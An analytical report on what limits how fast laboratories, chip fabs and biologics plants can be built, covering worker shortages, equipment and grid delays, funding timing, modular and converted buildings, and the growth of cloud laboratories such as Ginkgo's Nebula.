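News reports often cite a newer estimate that the American chip industry could be short of up to 157,000 workers by 2030. The Los Angeles Times' *Chip worker shortage puts U.S. semiconductor boom on the brink* (2026) says the shortage threatens to delay the construction of new plants, although the estimate doesn't include construction workers.

The *National Landscape Analysis*, which McKinsey produced in July 2026 with the SEMI Foundation and a national training network, projects that the semiconductor industry will need about 189,000 more workers between 2026 and 2030. According to TechEd Magazine, these are 104,000 engineers, 73,000 technicians and 12,000 computer scientists, so the total doesn't include electricians or welders. A shortage of engineers, technicians and computer scientists would mainly slow tool installation and the ramp-up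 of production, and the analysis warns of late start-ups and slower ramps.

The size of the shortfall is also uncertain. *McKinsey Study Puts New Numbers on U.S. Chip Workforce Challenge*, published by In Business Phoenix, gives the expected supply as 62,000 workers, which leaves a gap of 127,000, the low end of the range. At the high end, a gap of 157,000, the supply would be only 32,000. TechEd Magazine says the range holds even under optimistic assumptions, but *157,000 workers short*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, says the range assumes the country keeps training people at the current rate. If the opinion piece is right, the range doesn't account for any response to the shortage, although companies and colleges are already responding.

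Earlier estimates were mostly lower. In 2023, the Semiconductor Industry Association and Oxford Economics expected a shortfall of 67,000 workers by 2030, according to Semiconductor Digest. In 2024, McKinsey's *Reimagining labor to close the expanding US semiconductor talent gap* gave a range of 59,000 to 146,000 by 2029.

Job advertisements don't settle the matter. Karsten and Koslosky (2026), in *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce*, count 3,441 postings for American chip manufacturing between January 2023 and April 2025, yet McKinsey's *New tactics for new talent* counted 25,000 for semiconductor engineers and technicians in 2022. The two counts must define the jobs very differently. One advertisement can also fill many jobs, and companies have little reason to advertise yet for fabs that won't open until 2029.

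The analysis recommends continued public funding for the training network, which the SEMI Foundation runs, so the analysis's sponsors benefit from a large number. But nearly three-quarters of the employers surveyed said they had significant difficulty hiring engineers.

The Los Angeles Times reports that most engineering students choose better-paid work in software and AI, so higher pay would presumably attract some of them. TechRadar's *'We just don't see that there's enough technical people in the pipeline'* argues that pay isn't the problem, because typical compensation is $127,000 to $187,000. Raising pay would add engineers slowly, because they need years of study. Technicians can start sooner. TechEd Magazine reports that courses as short as two to eight weeks can work well when an employer is ready to hire. Samsung and SK hynix have also brought staff from South Korea temporarily,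 which helps their American plants but doesn't increase the number of trained workers worldwide.

### Equipment and power

Ordering early doesn't guarantee that equipment will arrive on time. McKinsey says that on too many recent fab projects, mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems arrived late even though the owners had ordered them well in advance and the suppliers had confirmed the orders.

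Every chipmaker depends on ASML for the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns on wafers. An order typically takes a year or more to fill. ASML sold 44 of the machines in 2024, and each one fills 40 freight containers, VerWey notes. A customer can pay for priority, but until ASML and its suppliers expand production, this makes another customer wait longer. Biologics plants have a similar problem on a smaller scale, since bioreactors and other key equipment can take about 18 months to arrive.

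Electrical equipment can take longer than either. In mid-2025, the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie put the average US wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks, or about 29 months. These transformers convert high-voltage electricity from the grid to a voltage a site can use. Switchgear, the switches and circuit breakers that control the power on site, often takes around a year.

A transformer can delay a fab if the owner orders it too late. In Exyte's American schedule, construction runs from month 14 to month 38.

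| Transformer ordered | Arrives | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| When the project starts | month 29 | 9 months to spare |
| When construction starts | month 43 | 5 months late |

To avoid the delay, the owner has to order the transformer by month 9, five months before construction starts and possibly before the permits arrive. Transformers rarely delay slow projects with careful owners, but they could well cause delays if construction speeds up. If an American builder matched Taiwan's 19 months, a transformer ordered on the first day would arrive 10 months after the building was ready.

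A new facility also needs a connection to the grid. VerWey reports that an advanced fab can use as much electricity as 50,000 homes. The utility has to study whether its network can carry the extra load, and it may need to build lines or substations, which require their own permits and transformers. In 2024 Dominion Energy, which supplies northern Virginia, warned that the largest new data centres could wait up to seven years for power. That is an extreme case, because the area has more data centres than anywhere else. Most laboratories use far less power than a fab and should be much easier to connect, but a large synchrotron or automated laboratory could face the same wait if it were built on a crowded part of the grid.

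### Late money and owners who wait

Public research projects get their money a year at a time. Suppose the builders of a $600 million machine could finish in three years by spending $100 million, then $350 million, then $150 million. If Congress provides only $150 million a year, they need at least four years. The machine also costs more, because they have to pay their engineers and managers for the extra year. When Congress doesn't pass a budget on time, agencies usually run on temporary funding, which generally doesn't let them start new projects.

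A subsidy can delay a private project if the company waits for it. TSMC waited to see how much help it would get before setting a date for its second Arizona fab. The CHIPS Act became law in August 2022, but the government didn't finalise Micron's award of up to $6.2 billion until December 2024. McKinsey says subsidies are critical to how quickly a fab pays back its cost, and that companies have to negotiate with officials and meet detailed conditions to get them. A company that starts building before the negotiations end has to be willing to build without the money.

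Owners also slow down when they expect to sell less, as Intel did in Ohio. McKinsey found several chipmakers delaying spending for this reason while others couldn't find enough builders. It also found that companies that built fabs during the 2008–09 recession often stayed on schedule and within budget. Owners have less reason to build in a slump, but builders and equipment are easier to get than in a boom. A surge in demand for laboratories could therefore remove one cause of delay while making several others worse.

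### Micron in Taiwan

A labor dispute can stop construction even when demand is strong. On November 5, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Micron had stopped almost all work on a new memory fab in Taoyuan, Taiwan, because of a pay dispute with employees of its existing plants. Micron had budgeted $3 billion to $4.5 billion for the fab and planned to start production in 2028, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *劳资纠纷旷日持久 美光暂停45亿美元台湾工厂建设*, which relays the report. At the time, a shortage of memory chips had caused prices to soar.

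The Taoyuan union, which represents fewer than 3,000 workers, wanted Micron to share 15 percent of its operating profit with employees worldwide. Micron had signed an agreement in October with a larger union in Taichung, and Bloomberg's unnamed sources said executives feared workers might overturn it. The dispute involved the people who run the plants, not a shortage of builders.

Micron didn't address the fab in its statement to Bloomberg. The union told reporters that a company so eager to expand had no economic reason to stop, and that it suspected someone had leaked the story to pressure workers (姚, 2026, *外媒傳美光因勞資糾紛暫緩45億美元擴廠計畫 桃園工會：非官方消息*, on the Taiwanese site Newtalk). Tom's Hardware also found the timing suspicious, since the two sides were due to meet the next day (*Micron's $4.5 billion Taoyuan plant construction halted amidst labor dispute*).

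A week later the union conceded defeat, according to The Standard's *Taiwan union ends bonus talks with Micron after 'defeat'*. Only a handful of employees had gone on strike, for one day. But the two sides were back in mediation on December 4 and again failed to agree. In a statement that day, published in 聯合新聞網's *美光重申獎酬方案與長期留才承諾 持續與桃園工會對話*, Micron said that a fab takes about three years to build and often more than ten to pay for itself, so it needs stable conditions. It wanted an eight-year agreement. Micron didn't say in the statement whether work on the fab had resumed.

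If the reports are accurate, Micron stopped by choice, either because it feared years of disputes or because it wanted a better deal. It could wait more easily than a smaller company because it was also expanding in Japan, Singapore and the United States. A bigger construction budget wouldn't have restarted the work, though a more generous pay offer might have.

### What money alone can shorten

If only one owner has more money, it can hire workers and buy equipment that others wanted. If every owner has more money, they bid against each other for the same workers and equipment until more people finish training and suppliers expand. The table therefore treats the two situations separately.

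| Cause | Phase it lengthens | More money for one owner | More money for every owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental review and air permits | Before construction | Helps a little, through better applications and fees for faster review | Helps only if agencies can hire more reviewers |
| Local opposition | Before construction, sometimes opening | Can pay for roads or water supplies, but may not satisfy residents | The same |
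| Containment approvals | Commissioning and opening | Pays for more testing staff, but inspectors still decide | Helps only if there are more inspectors |
| Too few builders | Shell and, above all, fit-out | Yes, by outbidding others | Only after training |
| Too few engineers and technicians | Tool installation and ramp | Partly, by hiring from rivals or abroad | Within months for some technicians, years for engineers |
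| Late machines | Tool installation | Yes, by ordering early or paying for priority | Only after suppliers expand |
| Late transformers and grid connections | Fit-out and commissioning | Partly, by ordering before permits arrive | Only after factories and grids expand |
| Annual budgets and late subsidies | Before and during construction | Yes, if the money arrives on time | Yes, until workers or equipment run short |
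| Owners who wait for demand | Any phase | Only if someone guarantees to buy the output | The same |
| Disputes with plant employees | Any phase | Only if the owner spends it on a settlement | The same |

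## Do modular, prefabricated and converted buildings save time?

An owner who can't find enough builders can try to reduce the work needed on site. In prefabrication, factories make parts of the building, such as pipe racks or equipment mounted on steel frames, and crews install them. In modular construction, a factory makes whole rooms, complete with ducts and wiring, and crews join them together. Conversion starts from an existing building, so crews can skip the foundations and most of the shell.

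### One laboratory, four schedules

The schedule below shows the months in which each task takes place. The durations are invented.

| Task | Built on site | Prefabricated parts | Modular | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1–6 | 1–6 | 1–6 | 1–6 |
| Foundations | 7–10 | 7–10 | 7–10 | none |
| Factory work | none | 7–16 | 7–16 | none |
| Shell | 11–16 | 11–16 | none | none |
| Transport and assembly of rooms | none | none | 17–18 | none |
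| Fit-out | 17–24 | 17–22 | none | 7–14 |
| Commissioning | 25–28 | 23–26 | 19–22 | 15–18 |

The modular laboratory opens six months before the one built on site. Four of those months are saved because the factory makes the rooms while crews lay the foundations. The other two are saved because factory work and assembly together take 12 months, compared with 14 for the shell and fit-out. If crews finished the foundations two months early, the laboratory built on site would open earlier, but the modular one would not, because its rooms would still leave the factory at the end of month 16.

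Suppose that commissioning can't start without a transformer, which arrives at the end of month 24. The laboratory built on site loses no time, because its fit-out ends that month. The other three wait for power, so all four open at the end of month 28. The converted building would keep its ten-month lead only if its existing electricity supply were large enough.

Making parts of a building in a factory also lets more people work on it at once. On site, ISPE advises against more than one worker per 400 square feet (37 square metres), because workers start getting in each other's way.

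### Equipment skids at Holly Springs

For Fujifilm's Holly Springs plant, suppliers across the United States mounted hundreds of pieces of process equipment on frames called skids. According to ENR, the largest skid measured 70 by 150 feet (21 by 46 metres) and held more than thirty tanks of 4,000 to 12,000 litres. After testing it at the factory, workers took it apart and sent it to the site on 25 trucks. Testing meant the supplier could fix any faults before delivery, but crews still had to reassemble the skid on site.

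Jacobs, the contractor, told ENR that it would have been unrealistic to recruit enough workers to do everything on site. The workforce peaked at 2,500 craft workers in summer 2024. The first phase covers about a million square feet, so ISPE's rule would allow 2,500 people at a time. Some of the craft workers presumably worked outdoors or on different shifts, but the site may have been close to the point where adding more would have helped little.

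The time saved by the skids is harder to estimate. Jacobs claims to have saved four months in the second phase, but attributes this partly to changes other than prefabrication. It also found that some parts, such as pipe racks carrying only a few lines, are more efficient to make on site. ISPE calls prefabricated cleanrooms "significantly faster" to build but gives no figure. Nobody appears to have published an independent comparison of similar biologics plants built with and without prefabrication. The first phase at Holly Springs still took about 50 months from groundbreaking to operation.

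### A plant shipped to Wuhan

A modular plant in Wuhan, China, has a better record, although the most impressive claims about its speed cover only part of the work. The Taiwanese company JHL Biotech ordered the plant as a KUBio, a ready-designed antibody factory sold by GE Healthcare's life sciences business (now Cytiva). Pharmaceutical Processing World's *GE Healthcare Life Sciences to Build KUBio Modular Biopharmaceutical Factory* (September 2013) reported that the plant would be fully operational from early 2015.

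A German factory made the plant's 62 modules while JHL prepared the ground in Wuhan. The modules travelled by truck, river barge and ocean ship, and had only recently left Europe when *Pills on Wheels* (Mckechnie, 2015) described the project for GE in September 2015. JHL held an opening ceremony on May 10, 2016, and BioPharma-Reporter's *JHL completes assembly of GE built off-the-shelf plant in Wuhan, China* (2016) gave June as the expected date for validation, which made the plant more than a year late.

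Several of the published build times come from companies that benefit from reporting short ones. Cytiva's *KUBio The story of JHL* is marketing for the product, and JHL described its own plant in a press release on PR Newswire. The trade press repeated similar figures in ChinaBio Today's *JHL Biotech Wuhan Manufacturing Facility Built in 11 Days Now Operational* (2016) and Envirotech Online's *Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing Facility Opens in Wuhan* (2016).

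| What the figure covers | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the modules until the building was watertight | 8 days | Cytiva |
| Assembling the building | 11 days | ChinaBio Today |
| Constructing the plant | just over a year | PR Newswire |
| Completing the installation | 18 months | Envirotech Online |
| Announcement to opening ceremony | 31 months | calculated from the dates above |

The 11 days are about 2 percent of the 18 months. After assembling the building, staff spent about four months getting the plant running, and it still had to be validated.

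Counting back 18 months from the ceremony gives a start in November 2014, more than a year after the announcement. Financing or finalising the order may have taken up that first year, in which case the building method didn't cause the delay.

JHL's KUBio plant in Wuhan seems more likely to have saved about six months than 18 months. Cytiva says a KUBio takes about half as long to build as a conventional plant, and JHL compared its plant with an industry norm of three years. But some estimates for conventional plants are as short as 18 months, and Cytovance expected to finish a small one in about two years. The Wuhan plant is small too, at 2,400 square metres, so a conventional version might have taken much less than three years.

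Some of that saving comes from the standard design, because Cytiva had finished the concept and most of the basic design before any customer decided to buy. A company building on site could save the same months by reusing an old design.

### BioNTech's containers in Kigali and Melbourne

BioNTech has tried to make vaccine plants even more portable with its "BioNTainer", a cleanroom made of six to eight shipping containers and equipped to make mRNA. Under the plan in BioNTech's *Factsheet BioNTainer* (2022), suppliers make the modules while local builders put up a hall to hold them. After delivery, staff connect the equipment, train local employees and carry out qualification runs before production starts.

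The first BioNTainer went to Kigali, Rwanda. In February 2022, BioNTech (2022) announced that it would arrive in the second half of the year and start manufacturing about 12 months later. At the groundbreaking in June, DW's *BioNTech builds vaccine factory in Rwanda* reported that manufacturing would start 12 to 18 months after delivery. In December, BioNTech's *Update on First BioNTainer for African-based mRNA Manufacturing Facility* (2022) said that the containers were finished but would not arrive until early 2023.

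| Date | Progress in Kigali | Next step promised |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | BioNTech presents the containers | Production in the second half of 2023 |
| March 2023 | Containers arrive | Doses in at least 12 months |
| December 2023 | BioNTech inaugurates the site | Test batches in 2025 |
| October 2025 | Construction continues | — |
| Annual report for 2025 | Two smaller units to be installed in 2026 | Application for a GMP licence in 2027 |

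The containers arrived less than three months late. BioNTech originally expected to be manufacturing 12 months after delivery, but it will apply for its licence at least 45 months after delivery. *BioNTech mobile mRNA vaccine labs reach Rwanda* (Africanews, 2023) gives the estimate for March 2023, and *BioNTech to build Africa’s first commercial mRNA vaccine facility* (Pharma Manufacturing, 2025) describes the site in October 2025. BioNTech's *Annual Report on Form 20-F for the year ended December 31, 2025* does not mention the test batches in its account of the site.

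The containers were a small part of the project. BioNTech's *BioNTainer-based manufacturing in Kigali, Rwanda* gives the facility's size as 35,000 square metres, with the first two BioNTainers to occupy 800, or about 2 percent. The company planned six buildings, and the site also needed storage, a warehouse and laboratories for about 40 quality tests on each batch. Staffing also fell behind schedule. The team had 20 members at the inauguration and was meant to reach 60 by the end of 2024, but had only about 40 a year later.

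Demand probably explains much of the delay. BioNTech designed the plant when COVID-19 vaccines were selling well, but its annual sales fell from €17.3 billion in 2022 to €2.9 billion in 2025, according to BioSpace's *BioNTech Starts Shuttering Singapore mRNA Manufacturing Site Amid Pipeline Pivot*. Its vaccines against malaria and tuberculosis, which the plant could also make, were still experimental. In 2024 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, offered up to $145 million for further units that make material for clinical trials. These will produce up to 500,000 doses a year, compared with the 50 million planned for the larger units. The Kigali plant is therefore poor evidence of how fast a modular plant could open if customers were waiting for its product.

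Melbourne is a better test, because the state of Victoria had contracted BioNTech to build a plant for local researchers. BioNTech announced the plant in December 2023 and broke ground in 2024. Builders finished the concrete frame in November 2025, and two BioNTainers were in place by mid-June 2026, according to *Unique medical research units welcomed to Melbourne with Woi-wurrung names* (2026), a notice from the state's industry department, DJSIR. Cleanroom Technology's *BioNTech facility in Australia reaches construction milestone with BioNTainer installation* reports that this was ahead of schedule. The plant opened in October, before the state's deadline of the end of 2026.

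BioNTech's La Trobe facility can't yet make medicines for trials. LabOnline's *BioNTech opens mRNA manufacturing facility at La Trobe* gives mid to late 2027 as the date for GMP readiness. That is at least three and a half years after the announcement and 12 to 18 months after the containers were installed, in line with the estimate BioNTech gave at the Kigali groundbreaking. Installing the containers also depended on progress on the building around them. If the building's frame was on the critical path, producing the containers more quickly would not have made the facility open sooner.

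BioNTech started research in Melbourne sooner by leasing a laboratory. It set up equipment in existing space at La Trobe University in mid-2025 and announced in October that it had made its first mRNA there, a year before the new building opened. The company plans to move the equipment to its own plant later. The leased laboratory doesn't make medicines for patients, but researchers can already order mRNA from it.

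### Transport limits and early decisions

Each of BioNTech's containers is 12 metres long, 2.4 metres wide and 2.6 metres high. Joining several makes a room longer or wider, but not taller. The most powerful electron microscopes can be more than three metres tall, and the 15,000- and 20,000-litre bioreactors in large biologics plants are even taller. Fujifilm's skid shows that larger equipment can travel in pieces, but crews then have to do some assembly on site. Jacobs told ENR that it made the parts as big as it could while keeping them usable elsewhere.

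Building in a factory also requires earlier decisions. In the invented schedule, the factory starts making rooms in month 7, while fit-out of the site-built laboratory starts in month 17. Scientists in the modular laboratory therefore have about ten months less to change their minds about benches, gases or ventilation. This matters little for a laboratory running standard tests, but it could be expensive for a research institute like the Crick, whose founders announced the building before deciding what research it would hold.

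Local rules can also affect a standard design. The Holly Springs plant had to meet both American and Danish building codes so that Fujifilm could use the same design in Hillerød. Its main production buildings are only about 24 metres high because Danish planners required buildings in Hillerød to suit the nearby Frederiksborg Castle. GE made the KUBio modules to Chinese, European and American standards, but staff still had to validate the plant in Wuhan.

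### Converting existing buildings

Conversion is quickest when the building already does nearly the same job. BioNTech's Marburg plant produced its first mRNA about five months after the company agreed to buy it. In 2021 BioNTech planned to build a plant in Singapore, starting that year and opening in 2023. Instead, it bought one there from Novartis in November 2022 and expected it to be fully operational in late 2023. The planned time was about one year for the purchased plant and about two for the new one.

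Other types of building can also be converted. Area Development's *On the Hunt for a Productive New Biomanufacturing Site?* (2021), an article for companies choosing locations, mentions a data centre near Seattle, an ice rink, a printing works, and empty shops and malls. The article, which draws on research by the property firm JLL, says that adapting existing GMP space can be faster than building new, but it gives no durations.

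These buildings have features that most offices lack. A data centre has a large electricity supply and cooling, a printing works has floors strong enough for heavy machines, and an ice rink has a high roof with few columns. Area Development recommends looking for similar features, including tall rooms, ample utilities, backup power and corridor floors thick enough for heavy equipment.

Ventilation is often the hardest part of converting an office. If one floor holds 50 people and the system supplies each with 10 litres of fresh air a second, the floor receives 1,800 cubic metres an hour. Ten fume hoods would remove about 12,000, nearly seven times as much. At a speed of 8 metres a second, their exhaust needs a duct about 0.4 square metres in cross-section, and the building needs another duct to bring in replacement air. If ten floors each have ten hoods, the exhaust shaft alone takes up about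 4 square metres of every floor it passes through.

The ducts also have to run above the ceiling, and many offices don't have enough height between floors. Freezers, gas cylinders and microscopes can be too heavy for floors designed for desks, or too sensitive to their vibration. Strengthening a floor or cutting a new shaft could use up the time saved by not building a shell. Offices suit work that needs little ventilation or heavy equipment, such as electronics or some kinds of cell biology.

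### How much space could researchers occupy?

Vacant laboratories avoid most of these problems, but their number depends on the market. In 2021 Area Development reported that companies struggled to find ready-to-use biopharmaceutical space in the United States, especially around Boston and San Francisco. Developers then finished many of the laboratories they had started during the boom, just as biotech companies had less money to rent them, so vacant space became easier to find.

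A rough calculation shows how much vacant space could add. Suppose a region has 1 million square metres of laboratories, and that:

- 5 percent of all the space stays empty because tenants are always moving in and out.
- Researchers can use two-thirds of the other vacant space. The rest is in the wrong place or lacks the power or ventilation they need.
- Half of the usable space is already fitted out. The other half is bare shell.

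| Share of space vacant | Occupied now (m²) | Could also be occupied (m²) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900,000 | 33,000 | 4% |
| 20% | 800,000 | 100,000 | 13% |
| 30% | 700,000 | 167,000 | 24% |

These vacancy rates are hypothetical and were not measured in Boston, San Francisco or Britain. At 20 percent vacancy, the region gains 100,000 square metres, about a quarter more than the Francis Crick Institute, which took more than five years to build. Researchers could move into half of the vacant space within months if they had equipment. Converting the shells would take about 18 months on the hypothetical schedule.

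Even at 30 percent vacancy, filling the usable vacant space increases occupied space by only about a quarter, and it can be filled only once. The result depends most on the assumption that two-thirds of the vacant space is usable. If only a third is, every increase in the table halves. Floor space is also an imperfect measure of how many experiments can be run, since a room full of automated equipment can handle many more than a room of the same size with a few benches.

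The calculation leaves out idle factories, some of which researchers could use. Anadolu Agency's *BioNTech, Almanya ve Singapur'daki üretim tesislerini kapatıyor* reported in September 2026 that BioNTech had found no buyer for its plants in Marburg, Tübingen, Idar-Oberstein and Singapore. BioNTech plans to shut the German plants between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028, and expects the closures to affect about 1,800 employees. Anyone who took over a plant before it closed could keep some of its experienced staff, while a later buyer would have to recruit and train a new team.

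## How fast have cloud laboratories and biofoundries grown?

Automation can let a laboratory run more experiments in the same space, because robots can work at night and at weekends. A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory whose users send experiments as instructions over the internet. A biofoundry is an automated facility for designing, building and testing engineered organisms or biological parts, such as a yeast altered to produce a drug. The categories overlap, since a biofoundry can also take orders remotely.

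### From protocol to data

Customers of Emerald Cloud Lab, a company near San Francisco, send in samples and describe their experiments in the company's command software. Robots and technicians carry out the steps, and customers collect the data from a cloud server, according to IET's *Automated cloud lab will handle all aspects of daily lab work*. Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company that engineers cells for other firms, offers a similar service that accepts protocols in ordinary English. Its software checks whether the laboratory can run the protocol and estimates the price, which starts at $39, according to Hoodline's *Boston Biotech Ginkgo Dumps Benches For Robot Labs And Cloud Cash* (2026).

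The laboratory then has to fit the experiment in around everyone else's. Ginkgo's automated laboratory, Nebula, consists of carts connected by a track, and each cart holds an instrument and a robotic arm. Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) told investors in August that the scheduling software looks for a time when each instrument will be free at the moment the protocol needs it. The track carries the samples from cart to cart, usually in plastic plates with many small wells. At each cart, the arm lifts the plate onto the instrument, which performs one step. For a protein experiment, according to R&D World, these steps include dispensing liquids, keeping the reactions warm and measuring how brightly they glow. The carts send the measurements back to the software, and the chemist or an AI model decides what to try next.

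People still do much of the work around the robots. They prepare and ship samples, load chemicals and empty plates, clear waste, repair machines and get each new protocol to work. A person at a bench would notice if a liquid foamed or was thicker than water, but a robot may mishandle it. Jason Kelly, Ginkgo's chief executive, told investors that suppliers usually test an automated system with water before shipping it and leave the customer to find out whether it works with biological samples.

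### Emerald, Strateos and Carnegie Mellon

The first commercial cloud laboratories opened in the 2010s, and few others followed. Transcriptic merged with another company in June 2019 to form Strateos, Emerald's best-known competitor. Eli Lilly had chosen Transcriptic in July 2018 to oversee a robotic cloud laboratory in San Diego. The laboratory launched about 18 months later, in January 2020, according to the dates in Strateos' *News and Media*. Strateos raised $56 million in June 2021 to expand.

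Less than two years later, in April 2023, Strateos reorganised to design private laboratories at its customers' own sites. The company attributed the change to growing demand for on-site laboratories, as did Outsourcing-Pharma's *Strateos shifts strategy to on-site cloud labs* (2023). Drug companies may well prefer to keep their samples and data in-house, but Strateos would have had less reason to reorganise if outside customers had been filling its shared laboratory. It is unclear whether the company still runs any laboratory itself.

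Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh planned the first cloud laboratory owned by a university. In August 2021 it expected to start construction that autumn and finish by the summer of 2022, at a cost of $40 million (Castellanos 2021). It had good reasons to expect a quick project, because the laboratory was to be a "carbon copy" of Emerald's, with nearly 200 types of instrument (MacDonald, *Building the World's First University Cloud Lab*), and would occupy 16,000 square feet (about 1,500 square metres) of a building the university already owned.

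The laboratory still hadn't opened in January 2023, according to Tradeline's *Carnegie Mellon to Open First-Ever Academic Cloud Lab* (2023). If construction began in October 2021 and was due to end in August 2022, the schedule had overrun by at least 50 percent by January 2023. The actual opening date is unclear. An undated Carnegie Mellon University page describes the laboratory as under construction, while a contractor's page, Strada's *Revolutionizing Research Through Automation at the CMU Cloud Lab*, presents it as complete. The $40 million was the planned cost, and the final cost may differ.

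Biofoundries have spread more widely. *Building a global alliance of biofoundries* (Hillson, Caddick and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Global Biofoundries Alliance, which began in May 2019 with 16 members, according to DTU Biosustain (2019), a Danish research centre. It has since grown to more than 30 members, or by roughly 10 to 15 percent a year. Experimental capacity may have grown at a different rate, because a biofoundry can join years after it opens, and a member with one robot counts as much as a member with fifty. Adding up the members of different networks could also count some biofoundries twice. For example, the Global Center for Biofoundry Applications brings together seven biofoundries in five countries, and some of the seven probably belong to the alliance too.

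### How much can Nebula do?

Ginkgo's Nebula laboratory is the best available case of recent growth because Ginkgo publishes more about its laboratory than most of its competitors do about theirs. Nebula had more than 50 carts in March 2026. In May, Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) announced a goal of doubling Nebula's size within the year, and by August it had 105 carts. Kelly said staff took about three weeks to install about 50 carts, connect them, fix the software faults that appeared and get the larger system running experiments.

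Those three weeks don't include building the carts, which Ginkgo had done in advance. Some of the instruments may not have been new either. Ginkgo spent only $4.6 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 (Ginkgo Bioworks, 2026). It sold the U.S. Department of Energy a 14-cart system for $4.7 million, according to SynBioBeta, and at that price 50 carts would cost about $17 million. Ginkgo's costs are lower than its prices, but it had probably bought many of the instruments earlier or taken them from its manual laboratories, whose work it is moving to Nebula. To the extent that it did, Nebula's growth added less capacity than the number of carts suggests, though it put existing equipment to better use.

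The number of experiments a laboratory runs depends on what counts as an experiment. On an average day, Nebula runs about 30 different protocols, or more than 100 if repeated runs count separately. Yet a single project with OpenAI included 36,000 experiments in six months, or about 200 a day, according to R&D World. Each of those experiments was one small reaction, and all 36,000 would fit on 94 plates if each plate held 384 reactions. A laboratory could therefore report a hundredfold increase in experiments just by using plates with more wells.

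Kelly argues that Nebula uses its equipment about four times as much as a manual laboratory does, because it runs all 168 hours of the week and a technician works about 40. That figure is better treated as an upper limit, because incubators and sequencing machines in ordinary laboratories already run overnight, and an automated instrument is idle whenever no protocol needs it. Ginkgo doesn't appear to publish the share of time its instruments are in use.

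That share could be low even on a busy day. Suppose Nebula runs 100 protocols a day, and each uses 10 carts for 20 minutes per cart. That is 20,000 minutes of use out of the 151,200 available on 105 carts, so the carts are busy only 13 percent of the time. But if every protocol needs the same kind of plate reader, the laboratory needs 2,000 minutes of reader time a day, and one reader can provide only 1,440. It would have to buy a second reader while most of its other instruments sat idle, and adding carts of other kinds wouldn't let it run more protocols.

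The data are too sparse to give a growth rate for the whole field. The number of carts at Nebula doubled in the five months from March to August, which would be a fivefold increase in a year. But Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) still gave the number as "more than 100" in November, and doubling over the eight months from March would be slightly less than a threefold increase in a year. Both rates are extrapolated from one large installation. Ginkgo's goal of doubling during 2026 is a more sensible guide, but it covers only one year at one company.

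### What the work with OpenAI achieved

OpenAI connected its GPT-5 model to Ginkgo's equipment and asked it to find cheaper ways of making a protein outside living cells. In each round, the model proposed recipes, the carts tested them, and the model used the results to choose the next ones. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that this cut the cost of production by 40 percent. The technical paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, gives the best previous result as the baseline and reports that the new recipes also made 27 percent more protein per litre.

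The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the limitations "significant". The main result is for one fluorescent protein, which suits automation unusually well because an instrument can measure the yield from its glow. People still handled the chemicals and improved the protocol. The project is good evidence that a model can run many rounds of a standard experiment, but weak evidence about experiments that need a new method each time.

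### From funding to first experiments

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a Department of Energy laboratory in Washington state, has bought two automated systems from Ginkgo. The smaller one, AMP2, is for studying microbes that live without oxygen. Ginkgo Bioworks (2025) announced the order in July 2025 and expected the system to be fully operational by the end of the year. Kelly and the energy secretary opened it in December, and SCI's *Autonomous labs and AI to boost biotech research* (2025) gave January 2026 as the start of operations. The wider research community cannot apply to use it until 2027, according to the Tri-Cities Area Journal of Business.

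AMP2 is a prototype for the Microbial Molecular Phenotyping Capability (M2PC), which will have 97 carts and more than 100 instruments. It needs a new building, and PNNL expects to open it by 2030. Construction accounts for only part of that time:

- In December 2021, PNNL held a workshop on what the facility should do, which Baker and Mans (2021), in *EMSL Science Drivers and Scope Workshop*, wrote up.
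- In May 2024, PNNL's *Microbial Molecular Phenotyping Capability (M2PC)* (2024) asked suppliers to come forward.
- In December 2025, Ginkgo Bioworks (2025) won a four-year contract worth up to $47 million.
- By August 2026, Ginkgo had begun work.

If M2PC opens at the start of 2030, it will have taken about eight years from the workshop. Half of that time passed before PNNL signed the contract, and faster robots or builders could not have shortened that half.

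The National Science Foundation (NSF) moved more quickly. NSF's *Test Bed* (2025) invited proposals in July 2025 for a network of "programmable cloud laboratories", with a deadline that November. NSF had named the winners by August 2026, about 13 months after the call. It first offered up to $100 million but awarded $380 million to 20 teams over four years. The Astera Institute, a philanthropy, is adding more than $20 million. NSF's announcement covers fields from biology to metals and electronics but gives no opening dates. The average award is $19 million, which would buy about 40 carts at the roughly $480,000 per cart that PNNL is paying for M2PC, if a team spent nothing on staff, chemicals or its building.

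Ginkgo is building the laboratories at Caltech, the University of Maryland and Northwestern University, and is supplying carts for another at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under a separate grant. Teams waiting for equipment from the same company could delay one another, although Ginkgo's three-week expansion suggests that it can stockpile standard carts.

Private companies have raised more money but disclose less about their laboratories. Lila Sciences, founded in Massachusetts in 2023 to build AI-directed laboratories, had raised about $550 million by October 2025. It was already running experiments when it launched publicly in March 2025, and it later leased another 235,000 square feet in Cambridge. Periodic Labs, whose founders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, started in September 2025 with $300 million to search for new materials. In December 2025, Google DeepMind agreed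 with the British government to open its first automated laboratory in Britain in 2026, also for materials research.

| Laboratory | Money committed | Space or equipment | Start of the count | First experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lilly and Strateos, San Diego | — | — | July 2018, partner chosen | January 2020 |
| Carnegie Mellon | $40 million | 16,000 sq ft, over 200 instruments | August 2021, plan announced | after January 2023 |
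| PNNL, AMP2 | $4.7 million | 1,800 sq ft, 18 instruments | July 2025, order announced | January 2026 (planned) |
| PNNL, M2PC | up to $47 million for automation | 32,000 sq ft, over 100 instruments (planned) | December 2025, contract | by 2030 (planned) |
| NSF network | about $400 million | 20 teams | by August 2026, awards | — |
| Lila Sciences | about $550 million | 235,000 sq ft leased in 2025 | 2023, company founded | by March 2025 |
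| Periodic Labs | $300 million | — | September 2025, funding announced | — |
| Google DeepMind, UK | — | — | December 2025, agreement | 2026 (planned) |

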